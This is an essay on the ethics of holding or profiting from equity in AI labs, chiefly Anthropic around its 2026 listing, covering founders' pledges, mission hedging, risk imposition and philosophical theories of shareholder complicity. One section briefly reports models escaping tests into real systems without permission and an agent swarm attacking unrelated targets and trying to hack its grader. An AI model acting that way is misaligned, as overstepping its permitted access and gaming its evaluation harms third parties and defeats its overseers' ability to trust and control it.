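# Ethical Objections to Profiting from Equity in Risky AI Labs

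## Who holds AI equity while warning about AI, and what they are accused of

Some people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe also own part of a company that builds it. The clearest example is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Its seven co-founders had already promised to give away 80% of their stakes. That pledge was worth about $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

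The promise did not persuade everyone. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Shareholders who even partly agree with Adler need to justify owning the stock.

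The prospectus is limited evidence of what the founders believe, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's list ran to 90 pages, according to The Week's *Anthropic* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". The founders' statements under their own names are better evidence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the 80% pledge in a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI, where he argued that people who grow rich from the technology have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences.

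The pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to Anthropic's filing, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom, as Sataua reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Its dollar value also depends on the share price. Sataua estimated it at $79.4 billion a month before the listing. Traders then briefly valued the whole company at more than $2 trillion, and within days at little more than $1 trillion. The founders could also give away most of their shares and keep control. They jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and each has a say in how to cast those votes as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing. The pledge therefore does little to answer the complaint that the founders are building the technology they warn about, though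 it does address the complaint that they are getting rich from it.

### Who the holders are

Equity is part ownership of a company. Most people hold it as shares, but some hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once an employee has stayed long enough. Owners gain when the company becomes more valuable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's holders should expect no dividends, so in practice they collect their gain by selling their shares.

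A risk-concerned holder is a person or foundation that believes AI could cause catastrophe and owns equity in an AI lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models. Such people work at several labs, but Anthropic's are the best documented because people who worried about AI founded it, staffed it and funded its first years.

Anthropic's seven co-founders got their shares by starting the company after leaving OpenAI in January 2021. Lichtenberg calculated in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) that each has about 240 million shares and that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Options and stock units make up only about 1% of each stake. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, each co-founder was worth about $20 billion at the listing.

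Employees receive equity as part of their pay. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many will become millionaires when they sell their shares. In February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Would-be buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. Many employees must now wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate most of their shares. It is hard to say how many of them are concerned about AI risk. Nolan found that most early staff came from the AI safety community, but the company has grown enormously since, and some newer employees may have just wanted a good job.

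Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's Series A, its first big round of outside investment, which raised $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). He also joined the next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX, and Anthropic named both men among its backers. Tallinn had funded AI safety projects for years, and the investment has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under human control, and he said of AI helping to build more AI, "That process needs to stop" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). Tallinn defends his investment by saying that he spends the proceeds on AI safety.

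Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna also invested in the 2021 round, and Moskovitz sat in on board meetings as a non-voting observer. He is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. On the day of the listing, he told the New York Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing" (excerpted in Jacobine, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026). He added that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down. The couple had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally.

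### Where the money goes

It matters a good deal who gets the buyer's money. In the primary market, an investor buys new shares from the company, which receives the money; in the secondary market, an investor buys existing shares from another owner, and the company receives nothing. Anthropic's listing combined the two. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered new shares from the company alongside shares from existing holders, and stated that the company would receive none of the proceeds from the holders' sales. The filing named all seven founders among the sellers. Two people could therefore have bought identical shares at the same time and price, with one person's money paying for the company's computers and the other's going to a founder.

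Mission hedging is investing in what makes a problem worse, so that money for fighting the problem grows when it is most needed. Suppose a foundation that funds AI safety research has $100 million and sees two possible futures. In one, AI progress stalls and AI shares lose half their value. In the other, progress speeds up, the shares triple, and safety projects need money urgently. If the foundation holds assets with a steady value, it has $100 million either way. If it buys AI shares, it has $50 million in the first future and $300 million in the second, more dangerous one. A mission hedger may want that pattern even if AI shares are a mediocre investment on average, which distinguishes mission hedging from ordinary profit-seeking for a good cause. The hedge also works with shares bought on the secondary market, since they rise and fall in value just as newly issued shares do.

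Most of the Anthropic fortunes came from starting the company or working there, rather than from buying equity as a hedge. The company's own charitable fund, which is separate from the founders' pledge, does work somewhat like a hedge. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, with another 2% at the board's discretion each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. One possible use is helping workers whom AI has harmed. Faster AI growth may increase the number of these workers, but it would also make the fund larger.

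### Five cases

People acquire AI equity, or money made from it, in such different ways that a single verdict on "AI investors" would probably be wrong about most of them. Five cases cover the main ways this happens.

Early investors, such as Tallinn, buy new shares while the lab is small, so their money funds its work. Anthropic said in 2021 that it would spend its Series A money on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems". Early investors also have access that later buyers lack, perhaps including a board seat, and their names may reassure others who are considering joining.

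The employee takes part of her pay in shares. She invests no money, but she gives the lab her work, which it may need more. She might have taken the job to make AI safer, or she might train the models that worry her. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic matches employees' share donations with shares of its own.

The next case is a saver who buys a few thousand dollars' worth of shares from another investor, through a broker, some weeks after the listing. The saver picks this company deliberately, knows about the warnings, and has no influence over what the lab does.

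Index-fund holders don't choose individual companies, because the fund buys every share on a published list. Anthropic joins one of the best-known lists, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December 2026, as Dina noted. Anyone with savings in a fund that tracks it will then own a small part of Anthropic, quite possibly without noticing. These people are probably the largest group of holders, so condemning them would mean condemning a large part of the saving public.

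The last case is a charity that is offered the proceeds. It may never have owned or wanted shares in a lab, but it has to decide whether to accept money that a founder, an employee or an early investor made from one. The charity may even exist to reduce the danger from that same lab.

The founders fit none of these descriptions, because they run the company. If an AI lab does wrong by building dangerous systems, the lab and its leaders are the principal wrongdoers, the ones who commit the wrong. People who are less directly involved are harder to judge.

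### The charges and the replies

Critics tend to run several accusations together. Pulled apart, they come to five:

- Complicity: the holder contributes to the lab's wrong, or joins in it, and so shares responsibility for it.
- Benefiting from harm: the holder gains from a danger that the lab imposes on other people, and may owe them something even if he did nothing to bring the danger about.
- Tainted money: the money is morally objectionable because of how it was made or who made it, so a decent charity should think twice before taking it.
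- Endorsement: owning the shares tells the world that the holder approves of the lab.
- Hypocrisy: someone who profits from the race to build AI has lost the standing to warn others about it, standing being the moral position a person needs to blame or warn without inviting the retort "what about you?"

The first three accusations require the lab to be doing something wrong, which its defenders deny. The charge of hypocrisy does not. A holder who calls AI development reckless but keeps his shares has a problem of consistency even if he is wrong about the recklessness, because he seems to be ignoring his own judgement.

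Holders have two main replies. One is that the profits pay for work that lowers the risk from AI, such as safety research or policy campaigning. Mission hedging is the most ambitious version of this. The other reply, which philosophers call replaceability, is that refusing the shares would change almost nothing, because somebody else would buy them and the lab would carry on as before.

The replies answer some charges better than others. If another buyer was waiting, the early investor's money made little difference to the lab, which weakens the charge of complicity. But he, rather than the other buyer, now has the gains. Giving them away helps answer that objection, though he has still associated his name with the company.

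### The separate worry about bias

People also object to AI equity because they think it biases judgement. A researcher with a fortune in Anthropic shares may find it easier to believe that Anthropic is the responsible lab, and a nonprofit that lives on donations from Anthropic's staff may go easy on the company. Transformer quoted an online commenter who predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded, of declining to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore is not neutral and her accusation is unproven, but the arrangement makes the suspicion understandable.

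The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy called for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

Bias is a reason to doubt what a holder says about AI. The five charges are about whether the holder does wrong by owning the shares or taking the money, and they would still apply even if his judgement were perfect. Conversely, a person could hold shares in a blameless company and still be a poor judge of it.

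Charities that turn the money down may be worried about bias, or they may think the money itself is dirty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives. It told Transformer that it has declined gifts "to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality", which is a concern about bias. A charity that objected to the money itself would have to refuse it even from a donor who could never influence its work.

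## Whether building risky AI is a wrong at all

People who object to profiting from equity in AI labs tend to assume that the labs are doing something wrong. The case against the labs consists of three claims: they have already harmed people, they put everyone at serious risk without asking, and they make a dangerous race worse.

### Harm already done

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He noted that nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic has also done a more familiar kind of harm by downloading books from pirate sites, and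 in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by their authors.

These are real grievances, but plenty of banks and carmakers have worse records, and a company can usually pay for such harms afterwards. Nor are they the main worry of an equity holder concerned about AI risk, who sees the break-outs mainly as a warning. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

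### When exposing people to risk is wrong

Suppose a man points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a sleeping stranger, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people think he wronged her, although he did her no harm. But every motorist also puts strangers at some risk of death, and hardly anyone thinks driving to the shops is wrong. Philosophers who write about risk have struggled to explain why the gunman's act is wrong if the motorist's isn't.

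Robert Nozick asked how natural rights theories should treat risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people have a right not to be killed, how likely must death be before an action violates that right? Any cut-off looks arbitrary, and a cut-off of zero would forbid almost everything. One solution is to let people take risks as long as they compensate anyone they hurt. Nozick thought this was inadequate for harms that people fear even when they know they would be compensated, and he saw that general fear as a reason to prohibit some risky acts outright. Compensation would be impossible after extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

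Judith Jarvis Thomson, who discussed the question in her essay "Imposing Risks" (1986) and in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a right against risk itself, in addition to their right against the harm. Lighting a gas stove to make coffee puts the neighbours at a tiny risk of dying in an explosion, and it seems odd to say that this infringes their rights. If she was correct, and AI turns out well, the labs will not have violated anyone's rights merely by imposing the risk. On her view, they could still have acted wrongly, because people sometimes ought not to do things that infringe nobody's rights.

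John Oberdiek argued in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risk can wrong people even when nothing bad happens, because it takes away their safe options. If someone hides traps along the paths across a field, a walker who misses them all has still lost the chance to cross safely. On his view, whether a risk is wrong depends on whether the person imposing it could justify it to each person who has to bear it. The account seems a little strained when the walker was never going to use the path with the traps. It fits the risk of extinction rather well, because nobody can escape that risk by moving to another town, as someone who fears a nuclear power station can.

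### What benefits and consent can justify

Suppose a lab's work has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended. Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, which would mean over 800 million expected deaths. His estimate covers AI from every company, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the risk to Anthropic.

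For any one person, the 1% gamble means weighing a 1-in-100 chance of death against whatever she might gain. If she has 50 years left, she loses half a year of life on average. If AI medicine gives her five extra years in the other 99 cases, she gains 4.95 years on average, about ten times what she loses. She might sensibly accept, and people do agree to surgery on worse terms.

The figure of 80 million deaths leaves out the benefits, so it does not refute this. Eight billion people with the same prospects would lose 4 billion years of life on average and gain almost 40 billion. If future generations count, the loss is far greater, because extinction would prevent them from existing. It also matters that everyone would die together. If each person faced a separate 1% risk, about 80 million people would die, and the survivors could learn from it and change the rules. With a shared risk, there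 is a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everyone dies and nobody is left to learn from it.

I have so far compared risky AI with no AI, which flatters the lab.

The realistic alternative is often slower AI. Suppose a more careful route would bring the same medicine ten years later with a 0.1% risk of extinction. The hasty lab is asking everyone to accept an extra 0.9% chance of death to get the medicine ten years sooner. A man with a year to live could reasonably accept that trade, but a healthy child, who will probably still be alive when the slower medicine arrives, would gain very little from it. Amodei knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

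Unlike the child, the surgeon's patient also consents. Nobody can ask eight billion people for permission, and if each of them had a veto, nobody could build an airport. So philosophers have looked for procedures that could stand in for consent. Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian puts up with other people's driving partly because she benefits from a world with cars, and because driving tests and speed limits apply to everyone.

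AI labs have much less authorisation to point to. Stanciuc reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei accepts that society must have a say. A legislature that has not yet acted has not really authorised anything, though the labs might argue that governments know about the danger and have let them carry on.

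### The careful developer's defence

Amodei's main answer is that other companies and countries would build powerful AI anyway, so the lab isn't adding the risk. The fair comparison is between a world with Anthropic and a world without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of dice with fixed odds. He argued that a model's danger depends on how its developers train it, whether they can see its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Carefully built AI could also help defend against carelessly built AI.

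He also thinks that a careful lab can improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop it first and the world would lose the benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

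Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% without the careful lab and 8% with it. The lab then resembles firefighters who burn a strip of forest to keep a larger fire from reaching a village. Although the firefighters put the villagers at risk without asking each of them, most people would thank them.

The claim that someone else would build risky AI anyway does little to justify Anthropic in building it. A looter can't excuse himself by saying that somebody else would have taken the television. The firefighters are justified because they make the village safer, and Anthropic's defence likewise depends on its making the world safer. Amodei concedes that a leading lab has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. Nobody has measured either effect, but if Anthropic's example cut the risk by two percentage points and the extra speed added three, the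 risk would rise from 10% to 11% and the defence would fail.

Coxon rejects the reasoning even if the race is inevitable. In a question-and-answer session that ifeng.com's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) relayed from Business Insider, he said that Anthropic's leaders were wrong to justify joining the race by its consequences, and that a person should stay out of such a race. Bernard Williams made a similar case famous in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them, and knows that if he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. Williams thought George could refuse without showing that refusing led to the best outcome. But a good reason to refuse doesn't prove that George would wrong anybody by accepting, and Coxon needs something closer to such proof to condemn the people who stayed.

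### Whether Anthropic is reckless

In January 2025, well before Anthropic's listing and soon after he left OpenAI, Adler called the race to build human-level AI a very risky gamble and warned that even a lab with good intentions comes under pressure when others cut corners. He later said that researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Because he was reporting their opinion, his remark is evidence of how far trust has fallen rather than of any particular misdeed.

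Coxon accused both his former employers of "gambling with our lives". He said their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not claim it was fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had been there for only four months, which limits what he could have seen, but his complaint was mostly a forecast. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

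The broadest attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came the day before the listing. It declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, while warning that such systems could escape human control. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They included the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and R. Jay Wallace, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible. Verdon presumably isn't worried that Anthropic is going too fast, so the signatories can't all have signed for the same reason.

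In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) summarised three more specific complaints from the organisers, namely that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Critics see the dropped commitments as a company abandoning its principles, but someone who believes that stopping alone hands the technology to worse people would have had doubts about those commitments from the start. The lobbying is harder to reconcile with the careful developer's defence, because a lab that excuses its speed by pointing to unregulated rivals ought to welcome rules that would bind them. Amodei has since proposed legislation with outside testing and speed limits on self-improvement, though critics thought an earlier Anthropic draft was too weak.

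There is also some evidence about the race itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, calling Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improvement. The institute, which campaigns against the race, cited a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improvement had sped up AI development nearly twofold. But a speed-up inside Anthropic doesn't show how much faster its rivals went as a result. Coxon, however, said that Anthropic had largely started the latest race and that its push forced OpenAI to drop side projects such as its video generator, Sora.

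An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's approach, telling Nolan that it had tried to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Legal experts told NPR that shareholders might make this promise harder to keep, since delaying a risky model could hurt the share price.

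Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argued that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In his view, Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks its methods can solve the safety problem with enough care and competence, but the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's character seems to come from disagreement about how difficult AI safety is, and experts disagree enormously about that.

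### What follows for a holder

A holder who thinks the lab is reckless faces all five charges. In his own view, he has a stake in a serious wrong, he gains from it, his donations come from it, his name lends it approval, and his warnings invite an obvious retort. He can't defend himself by saying that the lab is innocent. He may argue that someone else would have bought the shares, and whether they contribute anything to the wrong is a separate question about complicity.

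A shareholder who thinks his lab makes the world safer than it would otherwise be can deny complicity, because he sees no wrong to be complicit in. He may still be gaining from a danger, since his shares could rise as the technology becomes more powerful, while people who own no shares bear the same risk of dying. Believing that his lab is the least bad is also not enough to deny complicity, because a lab can be less dangerous than the others and still do wrong.

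Many holders are somewhere in between. Moskovitz wants every leading lab to slow down, and Tallinn wants labs to stop using AI to build more AI. Neither view implies that Anthropic should stop alone. A person can consistently believe that all the labs ought to stop together and that one careful lab would make things worse by dropping out. Anyone who believes both should strongly want an agreement and be suspicious of a lab that seems comfortable without one.

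If Anthropic is reckless, a holder who sincerely believes otherwise still has a stake in a reckless company, though he is less to blame if he weighed the evidence honestly. People who disapprove of a company don't always give up their shares in it. Coxon gave up a good deal of money by leaving Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested. But when he spoke to Mills the next day, he still owned equity in OpenAI, the other company he had accused of gambling with people's lives.

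## When a shareholder is complicit in a company's wrong

In a farewell post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people who fund or work on AI safety debate one another, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told readers that they should be "ashamed of your complicity in bringing about potentially world-ending technology". One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000, replied that it was a bad idea to dismiss such supporters.

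Elmore was mainly angry with people who work at the labs and with the friends who make excuses for them. It takes a longer argument to show that somebody who only owns shares is complicit too:

1. The lab does something wrong.
2. Owning its shares contributes to that wrong, or amounts to joining in it.
3. The holder knows this, or ought to.
4. So the holder shares responsibility for the wrong.

Even if the first premise is true and the lab is reckless, the second premise is difficult to establish, because a shareholder doesn't train models and, if he bought his shares from another investor, hasn't given the lab any money. Philosophers disagree about whether being an accomplice requires helping the wrongdoer or only joining in.

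### Joining in

Each of the crews that bombed Dresden in 1945 could truthfully say that the city would have burned without them. Some of the men felt responsible anyway, and Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), thought they were right to. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, quotes Kutz's principle that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" he makes. To take part, a person must see his action as his share of what the group is doing, but he need not want the group to succeed. As Katz (2023) explains in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, an airman who opposes the raid and flies only to avoid a dishonourable discharge is still taking part.

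Kutz would also hold people responsible for things their partners hid from them. *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?* (Smith, 2014) gives the example of two friends who agree to paint a house, one of whom secretly buys stolen paint. Other philosophers of joint action would clear the other friend, who would never have agreed if he had known. Kutz thinks he accepted that risk when he chose to work with someone else. Outside shareholders in an AI lab know little about what happens inside it, so they take the same risk.

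Kutz is surprisingly gentle with shareholders. In a passage that Smith quotes, he writes that "they have done nothing wrong by purchasing stock". He thinks they only have to help repair the damage when the company can't, in proportion to their holdings. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion causes an accident that costs $900 billion, and can pay only $300 billion before it goes bankrupt. Someone who owned a millionth of the shares, once worth $1 million, would owe $600,000 on top of losing the investment. Kutz therefore asks much more of shareholders than the law requires, since their losses are normally limited to what they invested. His remedy is better suited to a large accident than to extinction.

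Lawford-Smith thinks Kutz spreads responsibility too widely. In her example, Manu overhears that his colleagues want to play rugby in the park. He finds some picnickers in the way and tries to help his colleagues by kicking the picnickers' plates and spitting in their salad. His colleagues never asked him to, yet Kutz's principle seems to make them answerable for what he did. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who harassed a lab's critics to help the lab would implicate all the other shareholders, which is hard to believe.

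### Helping

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think an accomplice must contribute voluntarily to the wrong and must know, or be in a position to know, that he is contributing and that the act is wrong. How much blame he then deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible he is for his own act, how much he contributes and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Disapproving of the wrong counts in his favour but doesn't clear him, because they think disapproval is the least one should expect of anybody.

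Suppose two people buy the same shares in an AI lab on the same day. One thinks AI is harmless software, and the other thinks it might kill everyone. The worried buyer is more to blame because he knows more about the wrong, though the other may be at fault for not finding out. Investors who have spent years warning about AI are in the worried buyer's position, so they can't plead ignorance.

An ordinary shareholder's best defence is that he contributes almost nothing to the wrong. Lepora and Goodin multiply the badness of the wrong by the size of the contribution, and Katz worries that the result will be tiny even for a wrong as grave as slavery. It may not be tiny when extinction is at stake. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. A saver with $1,000 in a $1 trillion lab owns a billionth of it. If his contribution matched his stake, his portion would be 0.08 expected deaths,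 or roughly a 1-in-12 chance of killing somebody, which is a lot to answer for with $1,000 of shares. His real contribution is surely much smaller than his stake, but the potential harm is so great that the result may still not be small.

Philosophers who ask whether an individual contributes to a company's wrong at all have mostly discussed shoppers. Lawford-Smith considered people who buy T-shirts made in sweatshops. She concluded that a regular shopper should expect to be complicit sooner or later, because now and then one of her purchases will prompt a shop to reorder.

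Katz argued that people can contribute to a harm without making a difference to it. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man called Chen, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made a difference to whether he died, but it would be strange to say that none of them helped to kill him. Katz thinks the same about Carla, who buys a slave-made dress from a chain that has a million customers for such dresses and would still stock them if it had only ten thousand.

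Shareholders differ from Carla in two ways, one of which makes them less complicit and the other more. Carla pays the shop, but a saver who buys shares from another investor is more like someone who buys the dress second-hand. He may still help to hold up the share price. A high price, as Smith points out, lets a company issue new shares on better terms or use them to buy other firms, and it also helps a lab that pays its staff partly in shares. But this link to the company is much weaker than Carla's payment to the shop.

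On the other hand, Katz doubts that Carla joins in with the company, because she wants a dress and the company wants a profit. A shareholder usually wants the profit too. He is therefore harder to condemn than Carla if complicity means helping, but easier if it means joining in.

Even a weak reason to avoid complicity can be decisive when avoiding it requires no sacrifice. If a nearby shop sells an equally nice dress made by well-treated workers at the same price, Katz thinks Carla should buy that one. If that dress costs three times as much and she is dressing her daughter for the first day of school on a tight budget, buying the slave-made dress may not be wrong. Most savers can easily invest elsewhere, because they can choose from thousands of other companies. A mission hedger has fewer substitutes, because he needs something that rises in value when AI advances quickly.

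### Backing a burglar

In *Stakeholder Duties*, Sandbu (2012) imagines a burglar just out of jail who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. A backer can lend him the money at interest, like a bondholder, or provide it in exchange for whatever loot is left after the burglar pays himself a salary, like a shareholder. Most people would hold the backer partly responsible for the burglaries either way. Sandbu asks why, and whether the reason also applies to people who invest in large companies.

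The obvious reason is that the backer made the burglaries possible, but Sandbu thinks this reason doesn't apply to shareholders in listed companies. These companies raise money from so many investors that they don't need any one of them, and people who buy shares from other investors give them no money. If investors were responsible because they enable the company as a group, people who bought newly issued BP shares decades ago would be more responsible for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than those who owned the shares when it happened, which Sandbu finds absurd.

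The BP example is less persuasive when applied to early investors in AI. BP's first shareholders could not have foreseen the spill, whereas the people who funded Anthropic in 2021 knew what it planned to build and why that might be dangerous. If one of them had sold his shares in 2024, many people would still hold him more responsible than someone who bought a few shares last week. Each early investor also mattered more to the company. Tallinn led the first big round, and losing a lead investor would hurt a new lab more than losing a shareholder would hurt BP. Sandbu himself accepts that the first bank to lend to a business enables it if the business can't borrow elsewhere.

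Sandbu also rejects the view that a backer is responsible because he profits. Most investors hope to gain by selling their shares at a higher price, and other people can gain from the same events without owning any. Someone who invests in burglar alarms does well when burglaries rise, but he isn't responsible for them. The objection that an investor benefits from harm is separate from the objection that he is complicit in it.

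Sandbu thinks the backer is complicit because the burglar steals on the backer's behalf. He borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which Peter lets his wife Rita decide where they will go on holiday, and whatever she chooses is his plan as well as hers. The founders of a company likewise put up capital and agree to let a board decide how to use it, and anyone who later buys shares takes over their place in the arrangement. A bondholder only has a contract. Sandbu concludes that shareholders are generally complicit in what their company does and that creditors generally aren't, although a creditor might still have to sell his bonds if the wrong were grave enough. Norway faced the same question when it wrote ethical rules for its state fund, and it decided to treat shares and bonds alike.

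In Sandbu's view, ignorance and powerlessness can reduce a shareholder's responsibility. Someone who buys shares in an AI lab because he has thought hard about AI can claim powerlessness but not ignorance.

If Sandbu is right, a mission hedger could avoid complicity by buying call options from a bank instead of shares. The options also pay off if the share price rises, but they are a claim on the bank, so he would delegate nothing to the lab. This seems a little too convenient, because the bank would probably buy some of the shares itself to cover its promise, and the hedger would then have much the same effect on the world as a shareholder.

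### Wrongs done on a shareholder's behalf

Bruce Langtry's *The Ethics of Shareholding* (2002) draws a stricter conclusion from a similar idea. A company's board gets its authority from the shareholders, so it pursues the company's mission on behalf of each of them. A small investor usually can't stop a company from doing wrong, but she can easily keep it from doing wrong on her behalf by not buying the shares. Langtry therefore thinks it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently misbehaves, unless the buyer is able and willing to prevent it.

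Langtry argues that it makes no difference whether the buyer meant to approve of anything, because what people authorise depends on what they commit themselves to. Someone who signs a contract without reading the small print is still bound by it. Anthropic's shareholders would struggle even to claim that they were unaware of the existential risk, since the prospectus included a warning about it.

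Protesting doesn't help much either. Langtry imagines a shareholder who tells the board in writing that she doesn't authorise any wrongdoing. He compares her to someone who tells an agent to buy her a luxury car. If the agent buys a Jaguar, she can say that she never authorised a Jaguar in particular, but he still bought it on her behalf. For readers who find this too harsh, Langtry offers a milder rule, under which a small shareholder may keep her shares if she takes active and adequate steps to distance herself. Moskovitz could at least argue that his public calls for a slowdown satisfy this rule.

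People who appoint an agent normally rule out illegal and unduly dangerous methods without having to say so. A shareholder could therefore disown Anthropic's downloading of pirated books, as long as the board didn't knowingly tolerate it. She can't disown the building of ever more powerful AI in the same way, because that is what the company exists to do.

However, buying a share probably doesn't authorise anything. Most buyers never think about the board. Langtry replies that people often count morally as having consented to things they never considered, as when someone signs a contract without reading every clause. But a signature gives the other party a permission it didn't have before, whereas the sale of a share doesn't change what the board may do. Langtry could answer that it matters on whose behalf a company does wrong, even if buying its shares doesn't change how much wrong it does.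 That will persuade people who already want to avoid any part in wrongdoing, but probably few others.

The rule also applies to people who invest through funds. Langtry would forgive a fund for one careless purchase, but he thinks people shouldn't put money into a fund whose managers know that their policy will lead them to buy shares in a good many badly behaved companies. As a matter of policy, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 buys shares in several companies that build advanced AI. Langtry makes an exception for workers whose jobs come with a compulsory pension scheme, though he thinks they may have to lobby the scheme to screen its investments.

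The philosopher Avery Kolers argued that people who hold ordinary investments ought to withdraw from them. In Kolers's view, investors share responsibility for what companies do, and investment runs through the whole economy, so they have little hope of avoiding immoral activities. The abstract calls this an "austere conclusion", and Kolers softened it by allowing some investors to stay in as activists who press companies towards moral goals.

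Anthropic's shareholders will find it hard to use either exception. The founders have a majority of the votes on most matters, so the other shareholders can't outvote them even together. Smith notes that American boards don't have to obey most shareholder resolutions anyway. An activist could still ask awkward questions at the annual meeting, which sometimes embarrasses a company into changing. But someone who buys the shares to restrain the company should have a plan that doesn't depend on winning a vote.

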